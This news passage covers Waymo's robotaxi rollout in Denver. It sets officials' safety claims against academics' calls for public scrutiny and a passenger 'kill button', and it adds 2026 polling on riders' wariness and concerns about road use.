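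Polis and Mayor Mike Johnston also stressed safety when they welcomed Waymo in 2025, about a year before the launch. Polis said the technology, "done right, will improve safety on our streets" and give people more ways to travel. Johnston said it would make the streets "safer and cleaner" and that he couldn't wait for his first ride, Axios reported. Neither mentioned drivers' jobs in these statements.

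Amir Behzadan, a civil engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, wants more public scrutiny of the cars. He told The Denver Post that cities had held no public debate about them. He wanted Waymo to give examples of when people cannot rely on its technology, and suggested a "kill button" for passengers. Riders can already call support staff, who can pull the car over, and stopping a van instantly on an icy street could be more dangerous than letting it reach the curb.

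Frances Zhu of the Colorado School of Mines said driverless cars were already proving safer than human drivers in cities, but that a system failure could be catastrophic. She also agreed with people who feel left behind.

Many voters are wary too. In a Colorado Polling Institute survey from the summer of 2026, 58% of those who had never ridden in a self-driving taxi said they were unlikely to try one, and 32% said they were likely to.

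Denver's transportation chief, Amy Ford, said the mayor wants affordable, shared transportation that reduces the number of cars carrying only one person. Waymo could help if it persuades people to give up their own cars. But a robotaxi carrying one passenger takes up as much road as a private car, and it also drives to the pickup empty.
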